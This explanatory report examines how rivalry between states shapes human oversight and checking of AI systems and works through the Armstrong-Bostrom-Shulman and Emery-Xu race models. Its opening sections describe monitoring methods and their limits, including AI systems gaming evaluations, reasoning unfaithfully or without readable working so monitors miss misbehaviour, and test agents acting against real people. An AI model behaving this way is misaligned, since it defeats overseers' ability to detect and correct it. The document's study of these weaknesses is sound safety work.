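# How rivalry between states affects human oversight and verification of AI systems

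## What it means to check an AI system, and why a rival might matter

Governments that build or buy advanced AI systems have to decide how thoroughly to check them before relying on them, and competition with other states can change that decision. Suppose a government project has a new system that speeds up its research many times over. Some of the system's results look wrong, and nobody on the staff can explain them. Further tests would take two months, and the country's intelligence service thinks a rival state is two months behind. If the project stops to test, it may lose its lead. If it carries on, it may come to depend on a system that works against it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, puts an American company in almost exactly this position.

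The tests are motivated by the fear of misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. A check is any step people take to find out whether they can trust a system or its account of itself. Human oversight depends on checks because people can correct or stop a system only if they have the information, time and authority to do so.

### The main kinds of check and what they cost

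The most familiar check is a test before use. Developers give the system tasks, including some that tempt it to misbehave, and look at what it does. The main drawback is the calendar time this takes, and problems during testing can add to it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. It was not ready to resume most of its testing until the start of October, a delay that would have used up a good part of a project's two-month lead over a rival.

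More time does not fix every weakness of testing. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI drawing on interviews with 25 experts, describe "evaluation gaming", in which a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. They think this already threatens the validity of some tests for misalignment.

Once an AI system is in use, developers commonly have a second model review its actions and the text in which it plans them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls this typical practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered version that starts with probes of the system's internal signals, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and finally a human response. Layers make sense because a good reviewer uses a lot of computing power.

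A footnote in *AI 2027* gives an example of how computing power limits monitoring. The project sets aside 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and its monitor is a smaller model that needs a tenth as much as the system it watches. Watching everything would take about 10% of the project's computing power, so 1% is enough to watch about a tenth of the system's forward passes (single runs of the network that each produce a small piece of output). A monitor that needed as much computing power as the system could watch only 1% of them. One that needed a hundredth as much could watch everything, but it would probably be far less capable than the system and easier to fool.

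If a monitor checks a random tenth of an AI system's steps, its chance of seeing any part of a harmful plan depends on how many steps the plan takes. The chance is 10% for a plan with one step and about 90% (1 − 0.9²²) for a plan with 22 separate steps. To catch the plan, the monitor must also recognise that what it sees is harmful.

The checker also has to make different mistakes from the system it watches. A cross-check uses an independent source, such as another model, another team or another country's inspectors. Two models with similar training may not be very independent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that when the checker and the system have the same blind spots, the share of work that counts as checked can hold steady while the quality of that work falls.

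Many current models work through hard problems in text before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people or other models can read it. Taylor and colleagues rate it the most informative signal that overseers now have. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) were more guarded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They described monitoring the text as promising but possibly fragile, and noted that some misbehaviour gets past it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for the method to work, including that complex reasoning has to pass through the text and that people can still read it.

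The first of those conditions is getting weaker. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. A model that can work out more without writing it down can leave more out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

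Keeping the reasoning readable may also reduce performance. In *AI 2027*, the company builds a more transparent model that speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for its predecessor. At those rates, the transparent model needs three and a half months to do what the other did in one. The numbers are guesses, but they show why a project in a hurry might prefer a model whose reasoning it cannot read.

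Researchers can also examine a system's internals, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Companies have begun to use simple versions of this in some products. The more ambitious methods remain experimental, and Taylor and colleagues do not think they are mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The work mostly takes skilled research time, and it requires full access to the system. In a December 2026 follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

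Outside auditors did not build the system and gain nothing from an early launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent testing of leading systems by Britain's AISI before and after release. Auditors need access, but a developer with secrets to protect has reasons to limit it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. An auditor with only a customer's access would see less of that reasoning than the company's own staff can.

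### Why an explanation needs checking too

When people ask an AI system why it did something, the answer is another output of the system they are trying to check, and it may be incomplete or false. *Beyond Training* cites research in which models' written reasoning sometimes did not accurately reflect their actual computation. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

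People can test an explanation much as they test behaviour. For example, a system that advises a navy might mark a ship as hostile and explain that the ship changed course. Testers can rerun the case with the ship keeping its course and everything else the same. If the system still marks the ship as hostile, the change of course was not the whole reason and may not have been the reason at all. Tests like this take many runs, and a pass proves less than a failure does, since the explanation may be wrong in some case that nobody tried. So in the opening example, the system's reassuring explanation of its own odd results is a poor reason to skip the two months of testing.

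### What rivalry does to the decision

Nearly every check uses time, computing power or staff that the project could use to get ahead. The literature on AI races therefore assumes a safety-performance trade-off, in which work on safety slows a competitor down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) state flatly that it is faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks, without regard for its safety. That is plausible for a check that halts work for two months, but less obviously true of a quick test that catches a fault before a year of work depends on it.

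A rough inequality helps show why a rival might matter. Let *p* be the chance that further testing finds a serious flaw and lets the project fix it, *L* the loss from using the system with that flaw, and *D* the loss from the delay. Testing is worthwhile if *p* × *L* > *D*. If *D* is 10 and *L* is 100, the project should test whenever *p* is above 10%.

Rivalry can raise *D*. A two-month delay uses up the whole lead over a competitor two months behind, but only a small part of a two-year lead. Officials decide using an estimate of their lead, which may be wrong. Some may also come to see second place as a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that leaders could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Once *D* is as large as *L*, the tests are not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

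A race can also cut the time for testing and pull money and researchers away from safety work, as Rendall and colleagues expect. War shortens the time further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how armies in Ukraine prove AI-enabled weapons in combat rather than on test ranges, which shortens the planning horizon of every other military watching.

Secrecy affects *p* because a project that hides its work from a foreign government will usually hide it from outside reviewers too, and fewer independent reviewers find fewer flaws. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

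These effects of rivalry discourage checking, but others encourage it. An unreliable military system is a greater liability when a capable opponent could exploit its failures, so rivalry can raise the loss from a flaw (*L*) as well as the loss from delay (*D*). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations in which language models played national decision-makers and escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Such results give military commanders a self-interested reason to test. If rivalry doubles both *D* and *L*, the project in the example should still test whenever *p* is above 10%.

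Fear of sabotage by a rival's agents can have a similar effect. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A government that expects sabotage has reason to inspect its own systems for tampering, and its inspectors may also find flaws that no enemy introduced. But they may stop looking once they are satisfied that no enemy has tampered with the systems, which would leave any misalignment undetected.

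A lead over rivals can also give a country time to check its AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead on safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a leader who wants to use the lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

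Catalini and colleagues have both tendencies in a single paper. In their account of an arms race, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* × *m*(rival), with *ψ* > 0

The factor *ψ* measures how much the rivalry matters. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses alone loses ground on this measure, and both sides cut safety to the lowest level they can get away with. But the formula has no term for the harm a faulty system does to the state that owns it, so the gloomy result is close to an assumption. The same authors' model of organisations that deploy AI does include this harm. In that model, a firm spends on checking until the next unit of checking costs as much as the losses it prevents, so checking budgets rise with the losses a failure would cause. For that reason, they list defence among the fields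 where experts will find work as checkers.

### Rival states and rival companies

Companies also race, for some of the same reasons as states. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to competing laboratories and competing states. The company in *AI 2027* wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against its American competitors. When such a company shortens its tests, observers and even the company itself may be unable to tell which race was responsible.

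Politics also links commercial competition to rivalry between states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules. A company that wants fewer checks for commercial reasons can therefore make a national-security argument for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, notes that competitive pressures might worsen geopolitical tensions, or vice versa.

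The distinction matters most for remedies. A government can require every company under its laws to run the same tests, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor by testing. No authority can require the same of the United States and China, which is why Rendall and colleagues think a race to the bottom between states is harder to control.

### Two meanings of "verification"

States that want to slow down together would need to confirm that each was keeping the agreement. Arms-control specialists call this "verification", but Catalini and colleagues use the word for finding out whether an AI system's output is sound. It is clearer to call the first *treaty verification* and the second *checking*.

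The two tasks call for different evidence. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts on both sides could accept such a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz see nothing comparable yet for AI, since methods for examining a network's internals do not give results that all experts would accept as conclusive. A state might also comply with every term of a treaty, for example by staying under a limit on computing power, and still run a badly misaligned system.

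Evidence on whether rivalry reduces or increases checking comes from mathematical models of races, the historical record of what states did with intelligence about rival weapons, and an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind. It also comes from fictional scenarios and role-played crises, the US military's 2026 AI strategy, the 2026 argument over slowing down, and proposals for agreements that each side could verify.

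## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Several later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The paper models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first, and how that changes when the teams know more about one another. In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If the same holds for governments, learning the truth about a rival's AI programme could make both countries less safe.

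### The race

In the model, *n* teams compete, and a team can stand for a company or a state. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI is used, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

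A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe the maximum *μ* as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. If full safety takes ten months of work, for example, a capability gap of 0.3 is a three-month lead, and *μ* = 2 means that the teams can start up to 20 months apart.

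Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### How much safety each team chooses

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the cut gains the team *εes*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

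*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* and can fit its safety to it. Take two teams, and suppose that safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kx*. A team beats its rival with probability *x*/*μ*, so trimming safety by *ε* costs it *εx*/*μ*. The gain is larger than before. A more capable rival also spends more on safety, which squeezes the scores closer together than the capabilities, and a cut of *ε* is enough to overtake a rival up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) more capable. Balancing gain and cost gives *es*/(1 − *k*) = *x*, and so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams the same reasoning gives:

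*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

Only strong teams are careful here. A weak team would seldom win anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting safety.

With public information, everyone knows every capability, and what matters is the lead *Δ* of the top team over the next. The runner-up can overtake only if it sets its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking therefore earns the runner-up just under *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stays put as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* can be at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader goes exactly that far:

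*s* = *Δ*/*e*

All three formulas have a ceiling of 1, since nothing is safer than total safety.

The paper gives only the leader's choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the runner-up's, which is (1 − *e*)*Δ*/*e*. If the leader is three months ahead and *e* = 1, it spends three months on safety and the runner-up spends none. At *e* = 0.5 the runner-up spends three months, so the leader can spend six. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of a control method that needs six months of extra work once the AI is otherwise finished. On these figures, a leader would do all of that work if it were six months ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) or three months ahead of a milder one (*e* = 0.5).

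### Two worked examples

Take two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. With no information, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, *s* = *x*/2. The better of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. The paper's formula for this case agrees:

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) = 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3

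With public information, *s* = *Δ* up to the ceiling. The paper averages the risk over all possible leads:

(*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + 1 = 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12

That is about 42%, so in this race each addition to what the teams know makes a disaster more likely.

If *μ* and *e* are both halved, to 1 and 0.5, teams with no information still choose total safety. With private information, *s* = *x*/1.5, and the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 4/9 and the risk is 5/9. The paper's separate formula for *μ* this low, 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), also gives 5/9. With public information, the risk is again 5/12, because it depends only on the ratio of *μ* to *e*.

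| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 10, *e* = 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

So public information is more dangerous than private information in the first race and safer in the second. Suppose the leader has capability 1.6 and *e* = 1. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.8. If it also knows its rival's, it chooses 0.3 when the rival is at 1.3 and 1 when the rival is at 0.4. The rival is equally likely to be anywhere below 1.6, so the average lead is 0.8. The extra safety when the rival is far behind would therefore exactly offset the lost safety when it is close, except that a lead of more than 1 adds no further safety. At *e* = 1 that ceiling accounts for the whole difference between public and private information. When *μ* is 1 or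 less, no lead can exceed 1, and the paper's formulas give the same risk for both.

When enmity is lower, a team with a given lead can take more precautions, so public information is safer until large leads become common. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, public information is safer up to a *μ* of about 1.67 and more dangerous above that.

The third row covers the case where capability matters a great deal. With private information, a team takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare. With public information, two strong teams that are close in capability are enough to lead to risk-taking.

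### What one intelligence report does

Suppose two states both believe that the leader is 0.6 ahead, and *e* = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Then both learn that the lead is only 0.3. The leader halves its safety level, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, although neither state's technology has changed. If they had instead believed the lead was 0.3 and learned that it was 0.6, the leader would have doubled its safety level.

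Armstrong and colleagues call their result a special case of an information hazard. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) and means a risk that arises when true information spreads. In many of that paper's adversarial cases, an enemy gains strength from what he learns, such as the blueprint for a weapon. In the race model, the harm comes from how information changes each side's incentives, not from anyone learning how to build something.

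Bostrom also discusses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can win because his opponent knows he can no longer swerve in time. In the AI race, one-sided ignorance does not help. If the leader wrongly believes it is 0.6 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.6. A runner-up that knows the gap is 0.3 can then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk of disaster is still about 70%. So a government would not make the race safer by disbanding its own intelligence service while its rival kept one.

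Other kinds of information have different effects. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom argues that publishing code and scientific results would bring competitors closer together, which in this model shrinks the lead itself. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it can intensify a race but also lets governments and the public prepare. Openness about safety techniques seems unambiguously good to him, as long as it does not reveal much else.

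### Enmity and the number of teams

In the model, lowering enmity always reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and public information, the risk falls from 67% at *e* = 1 to 42% at *e* = 0.5 and 23% at *e* = 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by competing firms to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that the loser values as highly as a win of its own, effective enmity halves, which lowers the risk in the two-team example from 67% to 42%. States could make a similar promise to share the benefits of AI, but the loser would have to trust the winner to keep it after becoming much more powerful.

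More teams usually mean more danger. When *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk to 60% with no information and to 67% in each of the other cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which shows that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

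Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. When capabilities are private and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at *μ* = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% at *μ* = 5. Only weak teams take risks in the private case, and adding teams makes it less likely that the best one is weak. This is a poor argument for encouraging more states to join a race, because it applies only where the danger is already small. Armstrong and colleagues add that the teams would have to stay ignorant of each other's capabilities.

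### How well the assumptions hold

According to the abstract of the 2016 journal version, the results are a guide to safer development if they persist in more realistic models. The 2013 abstract lacks this condition.

The case with no information is the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since a real state will have at least some idea of how to build the technology. A government cannot forget what its own laboratories can do, so it can only choose between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues' general warning about knowledge does not hold for that choice, because whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on *μ* and *e*.

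The model also assumes that the team with the best score is certain to win. This makes a small lead so dangerous because the runner-up knows that cutting safety slightly more will win the whole prize. Real research involves luck, and when Emery-Xu and colleagues add enough of it to the model, public information becomes the safer case even at high enmity.

The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model assumes that each added unit of safety slows a project by the same amount. The arms-race result of Catalini and colleagues also depends on safety work slowing a project down, but safety work need not always do so. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally raises the provider's spending on safety. A military that buys AI from a contractor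 might also lead the contractor to spend more on safety.

The safety level a leader chooses in the 2013 model depends on how much safety work slows a team down. In the original model, a leader 0.3 ahead at *e* = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Suppose instead that the first 0.5 of safety did not slow a team down, perhaps because quick tests caught faults that would have delayed the work later. No team would then have a reason to go below 0.5, and the same leader could choose 0.8 without being overtaken by a rival at 0.5.

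Finally, each team moves only once, so the model cannot address questions about observing a rival and coordinating with it, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. In their own model, two firms can see each other stop. If the news travels fast enough, a firm can stop because it expects its rival to follow. If it travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news does not always help, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Knowledge of a rival can therefore make restraint possible when moves are repeated,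 which the 2013 model cannot show.

People may not behave as the equilibrium predicts either, although *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

### What "safety" would have to mean

The model represents safety with a single number, *s*, and does not include tests, monitors or auditors. Its result applies to checks on an AI system only if they both slow the project down and make a disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) directly links safety testing to slower progress, through an "alignment tax" on developers. A two-month test that halts the work fits the model well if the staff fix the problems they find. If they ignore the results, or if the system recognises the test and behaves well until it ends, the project loses two months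 and *s* barely rises. Monitoring a system after the race fits badly, because it can still prevent a disaster but can no longer make anyone lose the lead.

The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their AI systems are. Real developers do not, and much of the purpose of a check is to find out. The danger in the model comes from knowing about rivals, and nothing in it suggests that people are better off knowing less about their own AI system.

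Given the model's payoffs, such knowledge could change a team's decision if *e* is low enough. Suppose a team is about to win and believes that its safety is 0.8, the same as its rival's. A late test shows that its own safety is only 0.3, and there is no time to fix the fault. Using the system is worth 0.3 to the team, while standing aside is worth (1 − *e*) × 0.8. At *e* = 0.5, standing aside is worth 0.4, so the team should let its rival win. At *e* = 1, standing aside is worth nothing, so the team would go ahead unless the test showed that disaster was certain.

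## The Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model: when intelligence about a rival helps

In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of that model in their 2023 paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, but let luck partly determine the winner. They concluded that a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the better score almost guarantees victory. One of the calculations behind this conclusion contains an error, and correcting it weakens the case for openness.

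The competitors are now two states. Capability (up to a maximum *μ*), safety (*s*) and enmity (*e*) mean the same as before, and a state's score is still its capability minus its safety.

### How a better score becomes a chance of winning

The chance that state A beats state B is:

Pr(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's score − B's score)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever the scores, and as *m* grows the better score comes closer to certain victory. Suppose A's score is 0.2 higher, which is a two-month advantage if full safety takes ten months of work:

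| Decisiveness (*m*) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A state can also raise its score by cutting safety, and *m* determines how much this improves its chance of winning. If two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% at *m* = 1, but to 88% at *m* = 20.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper, suggested that how decisive a race to advanced AI is depends on how well researchers know how to build it. If they can build it by running known methods on more computing power, the state with more computing power will probably win, and *m* is high. If they need an undiscovered algorithm, the weaker side may find it first, and *m* is low.

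### What states do when they know the lead

Take two states that know they are exactly level. If one trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Winning is worth *es* more to it than watching the rival win, so the cut gains it *mε* × *es*/4. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it *ε*/2. The gain equals the cost when:

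*s* = 2/(*em*)

At *e* = 1, level states choose a safety of 0.4 when *m* = 5 and 0.1 when *m* = 20. In the earlier model, which does not include luck, they would choose 0.

For unequal states there is no such simple formula, but the equations can be solved numerically. With *e* = 1 and *m* = 5 they give:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Risk without luck |
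|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 62% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 71% | 42% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 80% | 17% | 0% |

Luck makes close races safer, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory, but it makes lopsided races more dangerous, because a careless runner-up sometimes wins. The size of the lead therefore matters less than in the earlier model. When both states learn that the lead is 0.3 rather than 0.6, the risk rises from 42% to 55%, compared with a rise from 40% to 70% in the earlier model.

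Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of such news. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. At the highest enmity, only the leader competes less. The runner-up's safety falls as the gap widens, but the overall risk still falls because the runner-up wins less often. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge prevents weak laggards from cutting corners, but these numbers do not support that claim. It is more plausible when enmity is low, because a runner-up then has something to gain from the leader's safe success and less reason to spoil it.

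*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different conclusion about when closeness between rivals is dangerous. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't deploy unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it may deploy despite the danger, and the shared risk can fall once it draws level.

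### The three information cases

The 2023 paper compares the same three cases as the earlier model: states know neither side's capability (no information), only their own (private information), or both sides' (public information). In the first two cases, risk rises with decisiveness except where the risk is zero. With public information, risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one that luck settles, although it does not rise throughout the range between them. No information is never more dangerous than private information, and public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high.

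The paper illustrates this with a race in which *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9. The risks with private and public information cross at about *m* = 6, where both are a little over 40%. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
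| Perfectly decisive | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Emery and colleagues give the private and public results for *m* = 4 and *m* = 7 in their draft. They label these results with an enmity of 0.2, but the numbers fit an enmity of 0.9.

Even on these figures the difference is modest. Public information is five percentage points safer at *m* = 4 and about six points more dangerous at *m* = 20, and in a perfectly decisive race the two cases are almost exactly equal. The choice of *μ* explains the tie. For a perfectly decisive race, the paper gives a threshold for *μ* above which public information is the more dangerous case. The printed formula contains a cube where the earlier model's formulas give a square:

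*μ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*)

This version holds when *μ* is at least 1 + *e*. At *e* = 0.5 it gives a threshold of 1.67, as in the earlier model. At *e* = 0.9 the threshold is below 1 + *e*, and the earlier model's other formula gives about 1.44, the value in the figure.

The private-information column has a more serious problem. The contest function adds luck to the final scores, but the draft's proof for the private case adds it to each state's capability, and then has the state choose its safety as if that sum were its real capability. A more capable state chooses more safety, so extra safety offsets some of the luck before it affects the score. This makes the private race more decisive than the public race at the same *m*, so the two columns can't be compared fairly.

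At *m* = 4, for example, the formula sets the safety of a state of middling capability at 0.53, but the state would do better with about 0.62 against a rival that followed the same formula. Solving the contest as the paper states it gives a risk of about 23% with private information, not 36%. Public information, at 31%, is then more dangerous, though the paper finds it safer in this race.

A simpler example shows why ignorance can help. Let *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, and suppose both states know only that one of them is either level with the other or 0.6 ahead, with equal probability. The possible leader chooses a safety of 0.76 and its rival chooses 0.56, which leaves a risk of about 32%. If both learn the truth, the table of leads above gives a risk of either 60% or 42%, an average of 51%, so the information hazard remains despite the role of luck. Cutting safety is less tempting while they are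 unsure, because each must allow for the case in which a small cut would probably not change the winner.

### When the loser's carelessness also counts

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered. But a state that loses the race may already have run dangerous tests, and its AI system could still do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner's safety count for a share *γ* of the total and the loser's for the rest:

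overall safety = *γ* × winner's safety + (1 − *γ*) × loser's safety

The original model has *γ* = 1. At *γ* = 0.5 both states matter equally. The 2022 draft suggests that *γ* would be close to 1 if one state suddenly found the crucial algorithm while every other system was still fairly harmless. *γ* would be lower if progress was gradual, because the loser would then have a powerful system too.

Lowering *γ* from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk in all three information cases, partly because each state benefits less from its own precautions. Two level states with *e* = 1 and *m* = 5 each choose a safety of 0.4 when *γ* = 1. When *γ* = 0.5, a unit of safety does only half as much to protect a state's own victory. The other half of its effect protects the rival's victory, which a bitter enemy does not value. Both states therefore halve their safety to 0.2, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%. Economists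 call this a public-good problem, as when countries leave it to one another to cut pollution.

The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, and weaker states take fewer precautions when information is private. Counting the loser's safety therefore adds more carelessness to the result even if no state changes its behaviour.

With no information, *μ* = 1.44, *e* = 0.9 and *m* = 10, the paper's formula gives a risk of 11% when only the winner matters and 51% when both matter equally. A government in such a race could test its own system thoroughly and still be in great danger from a rival's, which gives it a reason to share safety methods, even with an enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that such races may need regulation across several countries.

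### What a government could take from the model

In the public-information case, both states know both capabilities, and each knows that the other knows. A secret source inside a rival's AI laboratory informs one side without the other knowing, so the case is not a forecast of what a government would achieve by such spying. It applies more directly to open exchanges, such as mutual visits by inspectors, or to spying so thorough on both sides that neither can keep secrets.

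Intelligence helps most clearly when it corrects a false alarm. Suppose one state is 0.6 ahead but both believe they are level, with *e* = 1 and *m* = 5. Both choose a safety of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If they learn the true lead, the leader raises its safety to 0.70 and the risk falls to 42%. Unlike the states in the example that were unsure of the lead, these states were confident and wrong. An intelligence service that reports its uncertainty about the lead may therefore do more for safety than one that gives officials a single confident estimate.

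Officials can also misjudge how decisive the race is. A government that thinks the next big training run will settle the race will behave as if *m* is high, even if the rival could easily recover. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk in this way. In 2023 they could cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, but that view is now out of date. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect races to become more decisive in their final stages. They note that a state might cut safety only because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. Evidence that a lead is easy to lose could then calm both sides without revealing who is ahead.

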